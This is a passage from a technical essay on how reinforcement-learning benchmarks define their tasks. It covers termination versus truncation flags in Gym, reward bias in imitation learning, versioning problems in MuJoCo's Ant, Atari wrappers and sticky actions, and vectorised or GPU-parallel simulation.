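target = reward + gamma * (1 - terminated) * next_value  # correct
```

*Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an earlier workaround, a modified Gym interface that detects time-outs. Based on several implementations of PPO, the paper concludes that programmers often avoided the issue by assuming that environments never time out, or do so only on the last step of a batch.

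Gym's maintainers considered less disruptive solutions than a fifth return value. They could have turned `done` into a special boolean with extra information attached, or into an integer with four possible values. They could also have replaced it with a discount factor, as TensorFlow Agents does, where a discount of 0 marks a termination and a truncation leaves the discount unchanged. In all these designs, old code would have kept running with the error still in it, whereas a fifth value makes old code crash, so somebody has to look at it. The maintainers also objected to the discount factor because Gym describes only environments and leaves the solution method to the user.

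The maintainers disagreed about how abruptly to make the change. The contributor who wrote the new code, arjun-kg (2022), first made the two flags the default. Another maintainer replied that this would break a huge amount of code without warning, including online tutorials and university courses. They agreed on a transition in which version 0.25 offered the five values but returned four by default, and version 0.26 made five the default. The Farama Foundation's *v0.26.0 Release Notes* list this among the changes that break backward compatibility.

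Mismatches between four and five return values broke code in both directions. In the forum thread *EnvCompatibility problem on the number of parameters returned by step*, an RLlib user's environment returned five values, but a compatibility wrapper expected four. A thread on Autodesk's forum, *RL not enough values to unpack (expected 5, got 4)*, has the opposite error in its title. Developers at CERN found that their jobs failed with version 2.0 of Stable Baselines3 unless they installed Shimmy, a package that adapts old environments.

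These crashes are easy to notice, but a program can also run without errors and still make the old mistake. The Farama Foundation's *Gym Migration Guide* suggests `done = terminated or truncated` as a simple migration. This is correct for deciding when to reset, but a program that also uses `done` in its training target makes the same mistake as before.

Converted environments can cause the same problem. The conversion code that arjun-kg describes checks `info` for `TimeLimit.truncated`. If the entry is missing, the code copies `done` into `terminated` and sets `truncated` to false. An old environment that counts its own steps and doesn't fill in this entry will therefore report every time limit as a termination, and even an algorithm with a correct target formula will train on the wrong targets.

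With separate flags, the interface can also report that the agent reached the goal on the last permitted step, which the old interface could not express. Both flags are then true. The correct target is r, because the agent has reached a terminal state and no reward can follow. According to the Farama Foundation's *v0.25.2 Release Notes*, the conversion to the old format reports this case as a termination only.

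Current libraries report why an episode ended in different ways. Gymnasium's time-limit wrapper sets `truncated`, and another wrapper, `TimeAwareObservation`, adds the time to the observation for tasks that really end at the limit. Stable Baselines3 takes all five values from the environment but gives its algorithms one combined flag and the `info` dictionaries, so an algorithm has to look in `info` for the cause. *Design Decisions*, from the small library gxm, notes that if an environment restarts automatically, the algorithm needs the last observation of the old episode for its target as well as the first observation of the new one. The library's developers counted seven return values for such a `step` function and bundled most of them into one object.

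The environment's author still has to decide which flag is right, and the choice can change the best policy. Towers and colleagues give the example of a race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish is a termination, the agent should drive for the fastest time, even if the car would crash just past the line. If the finish is a truncation, the agent should drive as though the race continued, which is slower but safer. Gym 0.25 changed how its CarRacing environment reports the end of the final lap and gave it a new version number.

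### What episode length reveals about the reward

Some algorithms don't receive the reward and have to infer it from an expert's demonstrations (imitation learning) or from people's judgments of the agent's behaviour. Even a correctly reported termination can give these algorithms information about the reward they are supposed to infer.

If all episodes last T steps and there is no discounting, adding a constant c to the reward for every step raises every policy's return by cT and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. If a fall ends the episode, a policy that stays upright longer collects c more often. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz et al., 2026) derives this for a general model in which each step has some probability of continuing, and the added constant acts as an incentive to survive.

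A CartPole episode ends when the pole falls, so any constant positive reward teaches the agent to balance the pole. A Mountain Car episode ends when the car reaches the top of the hill, so any constant negative reward teaches the agent to get there quickly. According to the documentation of imitation, a library of imitation-learning algorithms, an algorithm can solve either task by learning a single bit, the sign of the reward. Success on these tasks is therefore weak evidence that the algorithm can infer anything more complicated.

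Moreover, some algorithms favour one sign before they have learned anything. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, studied this in GAIL, a popular imitation algorithm. GAIL trains a second network, the discriminator, to estimate the probability D that a given step came from the expert. The agent's reward is higher for steps that resemble the expert's. Implementations commonly assign a reward of 0 to everything after a termination, often without the programmer noticing, so the sign of the reward formula matters:

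| Reward per step | Possible sign | Effect on episode length |
|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | Zero or positive | The agent gains by prolonging the episode |
| log D | Zero or negative | The agent gains by ending the episode |
| log D − log(1 − D), used in the related algorithm AIRL | Either, but mostly negative early in training | The agent often ends episodes early at first |

Kostrikov and colleagues show the effect of the positive formula in a task with two states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. An agent could instead return from 2 to 1 once before going to 2 again and then to the goal. The expert never goes back, so the discriminator gives that move a reward of about 0. The move from 1 to 2 earns about 0.3 and the final move about 0.477 (in base-10 logarithms). With γ = 0.99, the expert's route earns 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.477 ≈ 0.77. The detour earns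 about 1.06 because it includes the move from 1 to 2 twice, so the agent learns to go in a circle.

In Hopper, where a fall ends the episode, the same bias helps. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with an untrained one that always returned 0.5, which gave the agent the same positive reward for every step. Without any demonstrations, the agent reached about a third of the expert's score and outperformed behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions directly. But on robot-arm tasks that reward speed, GAIL with the positive formula failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations. A researcher who tested GAIL only on Hopper could easily mistake the effect of the bias for successful imitation.

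*DERAIL* (2020) includes two small tasks that reveal whether an algorithm is biased toward long or short episodes. In both, the agent can either move back and forth until the time limit or go to a terminal state. Every reward is +1 in the first task and −1 in the second. An algorithm biased toward long episodes does well in the first task and badly in the second, and a bias toward short episodes has the opposite effect.

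Kostrikov and colleagues address this by also learning a reward for the absorbing state. They add an input that marks this state, so the discriminator can estimate whether the expert would have ended the episode there. The reward then doesn't automatically favor ending the episode or prolonging it. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) argues that this can fail when a task has several endings and only some count as success, because the agent may end the episode in the wrong way and still collect the reward.

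According to the imitation documentation, correcting the bias lets all algorithms exploit the information in the termination rule equally, but doesn't remove that information. Giving every episode the same length is a more thorough remedy. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) did this to make sure that its agents learned the task from human feedback alone. For simulated robots, it removed the rule that ended an episode after a fall and added a penalty instead, which the agent had to learn about from the feedback. For Atari games, it hid the end of the game and the loss of a life from the agent.

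The benchmark suite seals makes this remedy available to other researchers. *seals User Guide* (Gleave, Freire and colleagues, 2020) describes Gym-compatible versions of widely used environments that remove the episode boundaries and visible scores that would reveal the reward. In the experiments reported in *imitation* (2022), the seals versions of Hopper, Ant and Walker continue after the robot has fallen. HalfCheetah and Swimmer needed no change because they never end early. By default, the imitation library also stops with an error if a user trains GAIL, AIRL or its preference-based algorithm on episodes of varying length. It allows behavioural cloning on these episodes, which learns from individual steps and cannot use the length of an episode.

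Fixed-length episodes make training slower, since an agent that falls early spends the rest of the episode on the ground. *DeepMimic* (2018), which trained animated characters to copy recorded movements, ended episodes after a fall partly to keep this useless data from dominating early training. It also described the rule as a way of shaping the reward, which is why the rule is a problem in tests of reward inference. The imitation documentation accepts varying lengths where the termination rule reveals little of what the agent has to learn. If a robot has to solve a Rubik's cube, for example, ending the episode when it falls over leaves nearly all of the task to be learned. Researchers who use varying lengths should still disclose this prominently.

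## How versions, wrappers and randomness define the task

White's five Mountain Car packages contained four different tasks under one name. Gym and Gymnasium try to prevent such mix-ups with a registry that gives every environment a name, a version number and sometimes a namespace, such as ALE in `ALE/Pong-v5`. Calling `make("CartPole-v1")` returns that environment with its default wrappers, such as the one that enforces the time limit.

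Brockman and colleagues guaranteed that any change to an environment would come with a higher version number, because results from before and after the change would not be comparable. Their example was CartPole-v0, which would become CartPole-v1 if its behaviour changed. Gym later added CartPole-v1, which raised the time limit from 200 steps to 500. The agent earns one point per step, so a perfect score is 200 in v0 and 500 in v1. Without the version number, a reader could mistake a perfect v0 agent for a mediocre one.

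Towers and colleagues describe the rule as a convention, so it depends on maintainers noticing that behaviour has changed. An identifier also covers only the default settings. `make("Ant-v5", ctrl_cost_weight=0.1)` creates an environment that penalises large movements a fifth as much as the default does, but it is still named Ant-v5.

### Missing contact forces in Ant

Ant is a four-legged robot that has to run forward. Gym simulates it with MuJoCo, a physics engine with its own version numbers. In Ant-v2 and Ant-v3, the observation has 111 numbers. 27 describe the robot's position and velocity, and 84 describe contact forces, such as the ground pushing against a leg. According to the bug report *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3* on GitHub, all 84 were always zero with MuJoCo 2.0, even when the robot was touching the ground. The identifiers stayed the same because the change came from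 combining Gym with a new version of the engine.

The problem lasted for years. JamesKCS (2022) reported in *Contact forces are still zero in Ant-v2* that every contact force was zero over 10 million random steps. With MuJoCo 1.5, many of these values varied between −1 and 1. *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (2020) warned that the fault made results incomparable with earlier work, and used MuJoCo 1.5 for its experiments.

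The direct effect on scores is small. The Farama Foundation's *Ant* gives the contact penalty as 0.0005 times the sum of the squared forces, with each force clipped to between −1 and 1. Six of the 84 numbers belong to the fixed world and are always zero, so the penalty is at most 78 × 0.0005 = 0.039 per step. That is 39 points over a full 1,000-step episode, compared with Gym's reward threshold of 6,000 for the task. The agent also lost information that might have helped it run, and the effect of that loss is harder to estimate. One participant in the GitHub discussion pointed out that comparisons between algorithms remain valid if all of them use the same engine. Another worried that algorithm X might beat Y with MuJoCo 1.5 and lose to it with 2.0.

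Ant-v4 moved to a newer version of MuJoCo and left out the contact forces by default. The maintainers had compared runs with and without the forces and concluded that including them hurt performance. But the runs also used different reward functions, only one of which subtracted the contact penalty, so the scores came from two different tasks. A maintainer conceded in December 2022 that the justification was wrong, in a discussion that the website Lightrun reproduces as *MuJoCo.Ant contact forces being off by default*.

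| Version | Observed numbers | Contact forces by default |
|---|---|---|
| Ant-v2, Ant-v3 | 111 | Yes, but all zero with MuJoCo 2.0 |
| Ant-v4 | 27 | No |
| Ant-v5 | 105 | Yes, without the six that are always zero |

The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* reports that removing constant zeros from the observations made training with PPO 5–7% faster. Version 5 also corrected older mistakes. Previously, the left foot of Walker2d, a two-legged robot, had about twice as much friction as the right, and Ant received its one-point reward for being "healthy" even on the step when it became unhealthy. Episodes end at that step by default, so the reward mistake added only one point per episode, but the Farama Foundation says correcting it led to faster learning.

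The same identifier can also describe different tasks in different libraries. EnvPool is a library that runs many environments in parallel, and its page *Mujoco (gym)* lists 27 observed numbers for both Ant-v4 and Ant-v5. Gymnasium's Ant-v5 has 105, so an agent built for it could not take EnvPool's observations as input. Even within one library, a task can vary with the version of the physics engine. The Farama Foundation notes that MuJoCo's exact behaviour changes slightly between versions because the order of floating-point operations changes. A paper therefore needs to report the engine version as well as the environment version.

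### The usual Atari wrappers

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) runs games in Stella, an emulator of the Atari 2600 console, which draws 60 frames per second. Agents usually play through a set of wrappers instead of receiving these frames directly. Most of these wrappers became standard with the 2015 DQN paper by Mnih and colleagues.

Frame skipping repeats each chosen action for several frames, usually four, so the agent makes 15 decisions per second instead of 60. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) explains that this makes the learning problem simpler and the program faster. The wrapper typically also merges the last two frames by keeping the higher value of each pixel, because many games draw some objects only on every other frame. Frame skipping makes it easy to misread how long an agent trained. *Beyond The Rainbow* (Clark, Towers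 and colleagues, 2024) points out that 200 million frames are only 50 million steps, and that researchers sometimes use the two words interchangeably.

Frame stacking gives the agent its last four observations at once, because a single picture of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. With a skip of four and a stack of four, the agent's input covers about a quarter of a second and leaves out half of the frames. In *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Castro (2025) varied both settings for DQN on five games, with five seeds each, and found that they can greatly affect performance.

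Libraries also differ in how they fill the stack at the start of an episode, before there are four observations. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues found in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025) that Stable Baselines3 copies existing frames, while Dopamine uses zeros. They noticed this while investigating why five implementations of DQN performed so differently, although they gave more weight to a difference in how the agents explored.

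Reward clipping limits every reward to between −1 and 1. This lets researchers use the same learning rate for games whose scores differ enormously. But the agent cannot tell a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000, so it prefers two one-point rewards to a single reward of 1,000. Researchers still report the game's own score, so they evaluate the agent on a different objective from the one they trained it on.

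The fourth common option ends a training episode when the agent loses a life, even if it has more lives left. This marks an unfinished game as terminated. If an agent has three lives and earns 100 points with each, it can still expect 200 points after losing the first, but the training target includes none of them. This can teach the agent to avoid dying. Mnih and colleagues used the option in training and evaluated their agents on whole games. Machado and colleagues recommend against it because it relies on game-specific information and its benefit is doubtful. They cite earlier work in which it reduced an agent's performance.

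Castro found that the option to end an episode when the agent loses a life can also have a large effect on DQN's scores. It is off by default in Gymnasium and Dopamine and on in Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL. A related option tells the learning algorithm about a lost life but lets the game continue. Clark and colleagues compared runs with and without this information on three games and concluded that the scores are not comparable. Even a setting that a paper reports may not work as its name suggests. According to the Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes*, version 0.11.1 corrected ALE's new vectorised environment so that it ends episodes at a lost life when the user turns the option on.

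Some of these wrappers could instead be part of the agent, which can remember old frames, clip its own rewards and repeat its own actions using ordinary `step` calls. Machado and colleagues accordingly treat the time scale on which an agent acts as an algorithmic choice. Two algorithms with different frame stacks can still be playing the same game, as long as the researcher reports the difference. A comparison in which only one algorithm gets a signal for each lost life is harder to defend, because that signal is extra information about the game.

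### The Brute and sticky actions

The Atari 2600 has no source of random numbers and the original ALE added none, so each game began in the same state and the same actions always led to the same outcome. An agent could get a high score by memorising a sequence of button presses, without looking at the screen.

The Brute is an algorithm designed to do this. It stores everything it has tried in a tree whose branches are sequences of actions. Because the game is repeatable, one try shows what an action leads to at a given point. The Brute works backwards from the ends of the branches to find the sequence with the highest total reward. It then replays that sequence, with an occasional random action to search for something better. In a 2015 test, it outperformed the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

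Machado and colleagues proposed *sticky actions* to make memorisation useless. On every frame, the game ignores the agent's new action with probability ς and repeats the last action it carried out:

A_t = a with probability 1 − ς

A_t = A_{t−1} with probability ς

Here a is the action the agent chose and A_t is the action the game carries out. The usual value of ς is 0.25. A new action then takes effect immediately 75% of the time, one frame late 19% of the time, and more than one frame late 6% of the time. The average delay is ς/(1 − ς), or a third of a frame (about 6 milliseconds). With a frame skip of four, the game never carries out the chosen action only if it repeats the previous action on all four frames, which happens once in 256 times.

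An agent that watches the screen can usually compensate for such short delays, but a memorised sequence cannot adapt, so the delays add up. If the sequence changes from one action to another 20 times, it runs exactly as planned with probability 0.75²⁰, or about once in 315 attempts.

Machado and colleagues trained the Brute, DQN and an older method, Sarsa(λ) with hand-designed features, on five games for 50 million frames. The table gives average scores over the last 100 episodes, first without and then with sticky actions.

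| Game | Brute | DQN | Sarsa(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 3,501 → 3,123 | 4,173 → 3,411 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 4,687 → 4,552 | 2,098 → 1,851 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.2 → 31.6 | 32.1 → 31.8 |
| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,397 → 1,431 | 1,340 → 1,204 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 673 → 687 | 723 → 583 |

The Brute beat both learning algorithms on Asterix and Space Invaders without sticky actions, but came last on every game with them. Its score on Asterix fell by 96%, while DQN's fell by 11%. Sarsa(λ) lost almost a fifth of its score on two games, so sticky actions can also hurt algorithms that react to the screen, though much less than they hurt the Brute.

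*Dopamine* (2018) found that sticky actions usually lowered the scores of DQN and of Rainbow, an improved version of it, but Rainbow still scored higher than DQN. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reported that its agent's average scores were slightly lower with sticky actions, though it still beat the human baseline. The paper attributed the drop to a side effect of how ALE implements sticky actions. Part of the agent learns by predicting which action led from one screen to the next, and on some steps the recorded action was not the one the game had carried out.

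### Other ways to add randomness

Researchers had already tried several remedies. Mnih and colleagues began each evaluation episode with a random number of *no-ops*, actions that do nothing, up to a maximum of 30. This leaves the agent in full control, but the game is still repeatable after the start, so an algorithm like the Brute can memorise a good sequence of actions for each of the at most 31 openings. Machado and colleagues note that waiting at the start has no effect in Freeway.

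Human starts place the agent at a random point from a recording of a person's game. The agent faces a wider range of situations, but the game is still repeatable from each starting point, and someone has to choose those starting points. Scores also become hard to compare, because an agent that starts halfway through a game of Pong cannot earn the 21 points available in a full game.

The original Gym used random frame skips, in which each action lasts two, three or four frames. The randomness continues throughout the episode, so memorisation is much less useful. However, every agent has to use frame skipping and cannot react to anything that happens during a skip. The discount per frame also becomes random, because the number of frames varies from step to step.

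The environment can also replace some of the agent's actions with random ones, but a single wrong move can be fatal. In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid and loses a life by jumping off the edge. Sticky actions are less risky here because they only repeat an action the agent recently chose. An agent near the edge can switch to a no-op before it lands and will probably stop in time.

Machado and colleagues preferred sticky actions because the randomness lasts for the whole episode, doesn't depend on a choice of starting points, and works with or without frame skipping. ALE has enabled them by default, with a probability of 0.25, since version 0.5.0, according to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*.

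### Fourteen kinds of Pong

Gym's own Atari environments didn't all adopt this default. The Farama Foundation has listed 14 identifiers for Pong, which differ in the type of observation, the frame skip and the probability of a sticky action. Six of them show the variety:

| Identifier | Frames per action | Sticky probability |
|---|---|---|
| Pong-v0 | 2, 3 or 4 at random | 0.25 |
| Pong-v4 | 2, 3 or 4 at random | 0 |
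| PongDeterministic-v0 | 4 | 0.25 |
| PongDeterministic-v4 | 4 | 0 |
| PongNoFrameskip-v4 | 1 | 0 |
| ALE/Pong-v5 | 4 | 0.25 |

In PongDeterministic-v0, "Deterministic" refers only to the frame skip, so the environment still repeats actions at random. The suffixes v0 and v4 mark two settings of the same game, unlike CartPole's version numbers. PongNoFrameskip-v4 has no built-in frame skip, so a wrapper has to add it. If a researcher puts the same wrapper on ALE/Pong-v5 without turning off the built-in skip, each action lasts 4 × 4 = 16 frames.

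ALE 0.7 introduced the v5 identifiers. According to its announcement, *The Arcade Learning Environment*, these follow the practices Machado and colleagues recommended. ALE 0.11 cut the number of registered Atari environments from 960 to 210, keeping only the NoFrameskip-v4 and v5 families. The two families still differ in their sticky-action setting, and the Farama Foundation warns users to check it before comparing training curves.

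Two experiments can easily have the same written description but use different tasks. Suppose both train DQN on Breakout, which gives the player five lives, with a frame skip of four, a stack of four frames and clipped rewards. One uses BreakoutNoFrameskip-v4 with the default wrappers of Stable Baselines3, so its training episodes last one life and the game is deterministic. The other uses Dopamine's defaults, with episodes that last all five lives and sticky actions. If the second agent scores lower, the reason may be these settings rather than the algorithm.

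The papers could also differ in the available actions. The console's joystick and button allow 18 actions, but most libraries by default remove those that have no separate effect in a particular game, which leaves 8 in Phoenix. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) reports that this reduced set changed for some games between versions of the standard Atari library, which made a result on Breakout difficult to reproduce. The paper's experiments used all 18 actions in every game, as Machado and colleagues recommend. The v5 environments use the reduced set unless the user requests all 18.

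### Settings in recent papers

The 2017 recommendations have become common but not universal. Clark and colleagues follow them and withhold information about lives. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) also withholds life information and uses sticky actions and all 18 actions. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) uses a sticky probability of 0.25 and a frame skip of four but gives its model a single frame instead of a stack. In *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026), some runs use a sticky probability of 0.25 and others have sticky actions turned off. All four papers report their sticky-action settings, so readers can see where they differ.

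Four papers are too few to show how common such reporting is. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) reported that hundreds of papers had used ALE under several protocols, with different rules for ending episodes and different sources of randomness. In 2025, Castro was still asking researchers to state how their settings define the task and to publish their code and library versions.

Software defaults make it easy to use the older, repeatable games by accident. By default, EnvPool sets the sticky-action probability to 0 and follows the NoFrameskip-v4 settings. The Atari environment in OpenEnv, one of the new interfaces for language-model agents, also defaults to 0, according to Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation*. If a paper specifies only "default settings", the games could therefore be of either kind, depending on the library.

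Researchers who test language models on Atari have begun to change other rules. *AtariBench* (2026) gives vision-language models, which take images and text as input, a fixed 30 seconds of play and restarts the game immediately if it ends early. Runs usually last a complete game, so a model that plays cautiously gets more time to score, and the wording of the prompt can affect how cautiously it plays. The 30-second scores varied less between runs, but they cannot be compared with scores from complete games.

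Repeatable games also make it hard to estimate how much a score varies. If neither the game nor the policy involves randomness, 20 evaluation episodes will be identical, and their scores will have a standard deviation of zero. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) evaluated its agents on 20 episodes each. For one family of agents, it started most games with a random number of no-ops, up to 30, to avoid repeated trajectories. It includes scores from earlier papers only for reference, because those papers may have used different evaluation protocols.

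## How running many environments at once changes the comparison

Ten million training steps take almost three hours if each step needs a millisecond. Researchers shorten this by running many copies of an environment together in a *vectorised environment*, which controls them all through a single `reset` and a single `step`. With three copies of CartPole, `step` takes an array of three actions and returns a 3 × 4 array of observations, three rewards and three values for each end-of-episode flag. The copies run the same task, but each has its own random starting state and its own episode. The policy network can also compute all three actions in one pass, which saves more time.

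### When one copy finishes first

One CartPole copy may drop its pole after 20 steps while another balances for 500. If the first had to wait for the second, it would sit idle for 480 steps, so vectorised environments usually reset each finished copy automatically. *Deep Dive* (Towers, 2025) describes two ways to do this. In *same-step* mode, the `step` call that ends an episode also resets the copy. It returns the new episode's first observation and puts the old episode's last observation in `info`. In *next-step* mode, the call that ends an episode returns its last observation as usual, and the following `step` ignores that copy's action and resets it, as in dm_env. Users can also turn automatic resets off and choose which copies to reset.

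Here is a copy of the three-cell corridor, with an agent that always moves right:

| Call to `step` | Same-step mode | Next-step mode |
|---|---|---|
| First | Observation 1, reward −1 | Observation 1, reward −1 |
| Second | Observation 0, reward −1, terminated (observation 2 is in `info`) | Observation 2, reward −1, terminated |
| Third | Observation 1, reward −1 | Observation 0, reward 0 (action ignored) |

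Suppose a programmer wrote the training code for same-step mode but runs it in next-step mode. The code treats every call as a real move, so on every third call in the corridor it stores a false step, in which moving right from cell 2 leads to cell 0 with a reward of 0 and the episode continues. In a table of values, this wouldn't affect the other cells, because the target at a termination doesn't use the value of cell 2. A neural network shares its weights among all states, so the false step can affect other estimates. After a truncation, the algorithm also uses the last state's value directly.

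The opposite mistake, using code written for next-step mode in same-step mode, gives wrong targets at time limits. Suppose a time limit interrupts a wandering agent just as it moves right from cell 0 to cell 1. With γ = 1 and correct values, the target is −1 + (−1) = −2. But same-step mode returns the observation for cell 0 of the new episode, which is worth −2, so the code uses −1 + (−2) = −3, the value of moving left. The code also discards the first real move of the new episode, because it treats that call as a reset. With either mistake, the program may well run without an error.

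Gymnasium has changed its reset mode. Before version 1.0, the reset observation overwrote the final one, as the Farama Foundation's *Vector* explains. Version 1.0 switched to next-step resets, and version 1.1 supports both modes but keeps next-step as the default. Towers notes that software cannot convert one mode into the other, because they need different numbers of calls per episode. For the robot simulator ManiSkill, *Source code for mani_skill.vector.wrappers.gymnasium* fixes the wrapper to same-step mode, but the documentation describes next-step resets. That description probably comes from Gymnasium, since its example is CartPole.

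Next-step mode can be faster if resets are slow, according to the blog post *The Value of Autoresetting*. Suppose a step and a reset each take 10 milliseconds and the copies run in parallel. In same-step mode, a call takes 20 milliseconds if any copy finishes its episode, because the other copies wait for the reset. In next-step mode, the call takes 10 milliseconds. If resets take almost no time, next-step mode saves almost nothing and wastes one call per episode.

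### One process or many

Gymnasium has two general ways to run the copies. It can step them one after another in a single process, or run them in parallel, each in its own process. An environment's author can also write a version with NumPy, a Python library for array arithmetic, that updates all copies in the same few operations.

Towers and colleagues found that, on CartPole, the NumPy version was fastest and separate processes were slowest. On Lunar Lander, which has more complex physics, including collisions, the result depended on the machine. Separate processes were faster on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory, while the single process was faster on Google Colab, a cloud service with weaker hardware.

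A simple model shows why. Let a step take time t, let the exchange of data with another process take time h per copy, and let the machine have c cores. Then n copies take

one process: n × t

separate processes: n × (t/c + h)

Separate processes are faster only if t(1 − 1/c), the time saved per step, is greater than h, the time spent on the exchange between processes. If h is 50 microseconds, a step has to take more than 57 microseconds on eight cores, or more than 100 on two. CartPole needs only a few lines of arithmetic per step, so the exchange takes more time than the separate processes save. The model leaves out memory, which Towers and colleagues also consider important.

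### Compiled environments and simulation on the GPU

EnvPool replaces the Python processes with a pool of threads in C++, a faster compiled language. PufferLib similarly offers environments written in C. Weng, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *EnvPool*, measured how many frames of Pong per second each method could run with random actions:

| Method | Laptop, 12 cores | Workstation, 32 cores | Server, 256 cores |
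|---|---|---|---|
| One after another | 4,893 | 7,914 | 4,640 |
| Separate Python processes | 15,863 | 47,699 | 71,943 |
| EnvPool, waiting for all copies | 37,396 | 133,824 | 427,851 |
| EnvPool, without waiting for all copies | 49,439 | 200,428 | 891,286 |

The server had eight times as many cores as the workstation, but running environments in Python processes was only 1.5 times as fast on it. With extra tuning for the server's memory layout, EnvPool reached 1.07 million frames per second on Pong and 3.13 million physics steps per second on Ant. Each action lasts four frames in Pong and five physics steps in Ant, so an agent would make about 267,000 and 627,000 decisions per second. Training is slower because these tests didn't include a policy network or learning.

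The last row of the table shows EnvPool's asynchronous mode, which returns a batch as soon as a set number of copies have finished their steps, while the slower copies continue in the background. Which copies appear in a batch then depends on the machine's timing, so a seed no longer fully determines a run. Weng and colleagues report that replacing Gym with EnvPool didn't reduce sample efficiency.

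Even a fast simulator on the main processor has to send its data to the GPU, the chip that trains the network. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that this transfer can take up to 50 times as long as the GPU's computation. Brax and NVIDIA's Isaac Gym avoid the transfer by running the physics on the GPU too. Newer simulators of this kind include Isaac Lab and MuJoCo Playground, which uses MJX, a GPU version of MuJoCo. Jumanji, Craftax and JaxMARL run puzzles, a survival game and multi-agent tasks on the GPU. They use JAX, a library that can compile the environment and the training algorithm into one GPU program.

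*Learning to Walk* used Isaac Gym to train a four-legged robot to walk on rough terrain in under 20 minutes. It ran 4,096 simulated copies of the robot at once, each taking 24 steps between updates, for 1,500 updates. The total was 147 million steps, or more than 120,000 per second, counting the time spent on learning. Earlier learned controllers for similar robots had taken 12 to 120 hours to train.

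These simulators require tasks that consist of array calculations. Weng and colleagues point out that this excludes existing video games such as StarCraft II. Where a GPU version exists, the gain can be large. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning for Keypoint Positioning of Deformable Linear Objects* (2026) compared three combinations of PPO and a simulator for training robots to position flexible objects. Training was more efficient and the final policies were more reliable with parallel simulation in MJX, while simulation on the CPU was much less practical even with a faster version of PPO. Because the three combinations differed in several ways at once, the experiment cannot isolate the simulator's effect.

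### A million steps in 7,800 rounds or in eight

PPO alternates between collecting data with the current policy and using those data to improve it. Suppose the budget is one million steps, and each copy of the environment takes 128 steps between updates. With one copy, training lasts about 7,800 rounds (1,000,000/128). With a thousand copies, each round uses 128,000 steps, so training lasts about eight rounds.

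Both agents get the same amount of experience, but they face different learning problems. If the agent with one copy discovers a better way to behave in round 50, it can use that discovery to collect more than 99% of its data. The agent with a thousand copies collects its last batch after only about seven rounds of improvement, but its batches are much more varied, so each update is less noisy. Each of its copies takes only 1,000 steps in total, which is a single episode if episodes last 1,000 steps.

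Taking fewer steps per round would allow more rounds, but this works only up to a point. *Learning to Walk* tested this by changing the number of robots while keeping the total batch the same. With a batch of 98,304 steps, 128 robots take 768 steps each and 16,384 robots take only six. The policy became sharply worse with too many robots. PPO estimates the value of an action partly from the rewards of the steps that follow, and it performed poorly with fewer than about 25 steps per robot, or half a second of simulated time. Performance also declined slowly with too few robots, probably because consecutive steps of the same robot are so similar. The best compromise was 2,048 to 4,096 robots with a batch of roughly 100,000 to 200,000 steps.

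Short rounds also make it more important to account for time limits. A 20-second episode lasts 1,000 steps, or about 42 rounds, so time-outs can occur anywhere in a batch. Bootstrapping at these time-outs raised the total reward by about 10–20%.

*The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (2025) compared running 8 copies of an Atari game for 128 steps each with running 128 copies for 8 steps each. Both collect 1,024 steps per round, but the 128 copies covered a wider range of game states. The paper also found that training twice as often on each batch reduced performance, and that doubling the number of copies fully made up for the loss. Reporting only the total number of steps therefore leaves out settings that can change the result.

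### Why cheap simulation favoured PPO

PPO is an *on-policy* algorithm, which means it learns only from the current policy's data. *Off-policy* algorithms such as DQN, SAC and TD3 can also reuse old steps through experience replay. Reusing steps is a major advantage on a real robot, where every step is slow and expensive, but it matters much less when a GPU can produce 100,000 new steps per second.

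The store of old steps, called the replay buffer, can even become a burden. In *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024) give two reasons, memory and the number of updates. An observation in Craftax has about 8,000 numbers, and a buffer for DQN would take up around 30 GB on the GPU. DQN also traditionally makes one update per environment step, so 4,096 copies would require 4,096 updates after every call to `step`. Large numbers of copies also replace old data quickly. In *Parallel Q-Learning*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) calculate that 10,000 copies overwrite a million-step buffer every 100 calls.

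According to Gallici and colleagues, GPU frameworks therefore came mainly with PPO or A2C, a related on-policy algorithm. Antonin Raffin's 2025 blog post *Getting SAC to Work on a Massive Parallel Simulator* describes the resulting trend as "PPO, PPO, PPO" and traces SAC's poor results to overlooked details in task design and implementation. PPO's success in these simulators showed little about how well off-policy algorithms could do with equally careful adaptation.

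### Value-based algorithms with thousands of copies

Parallel Q-Learning adapts DDPG, an off-policy algorithm for continuous actions, to collect data, update the policy and update the value estimates in three parallel processes. Each copy of the environment explores with a different amount of random noise, so researchers don't have to find one setting that suits the task. Parallel Q-Learning learned faster than PPO, SAC and ordinary DDPG on five of six Isaac Gym tasks. The number of copies affected the comparison. On a difficult task with a robot hand, PPO became much worse with fewer copies, while Parallel Q-Learning remained stable until there were only 256. A small replay buffer of one to five million steps was enough for good results.

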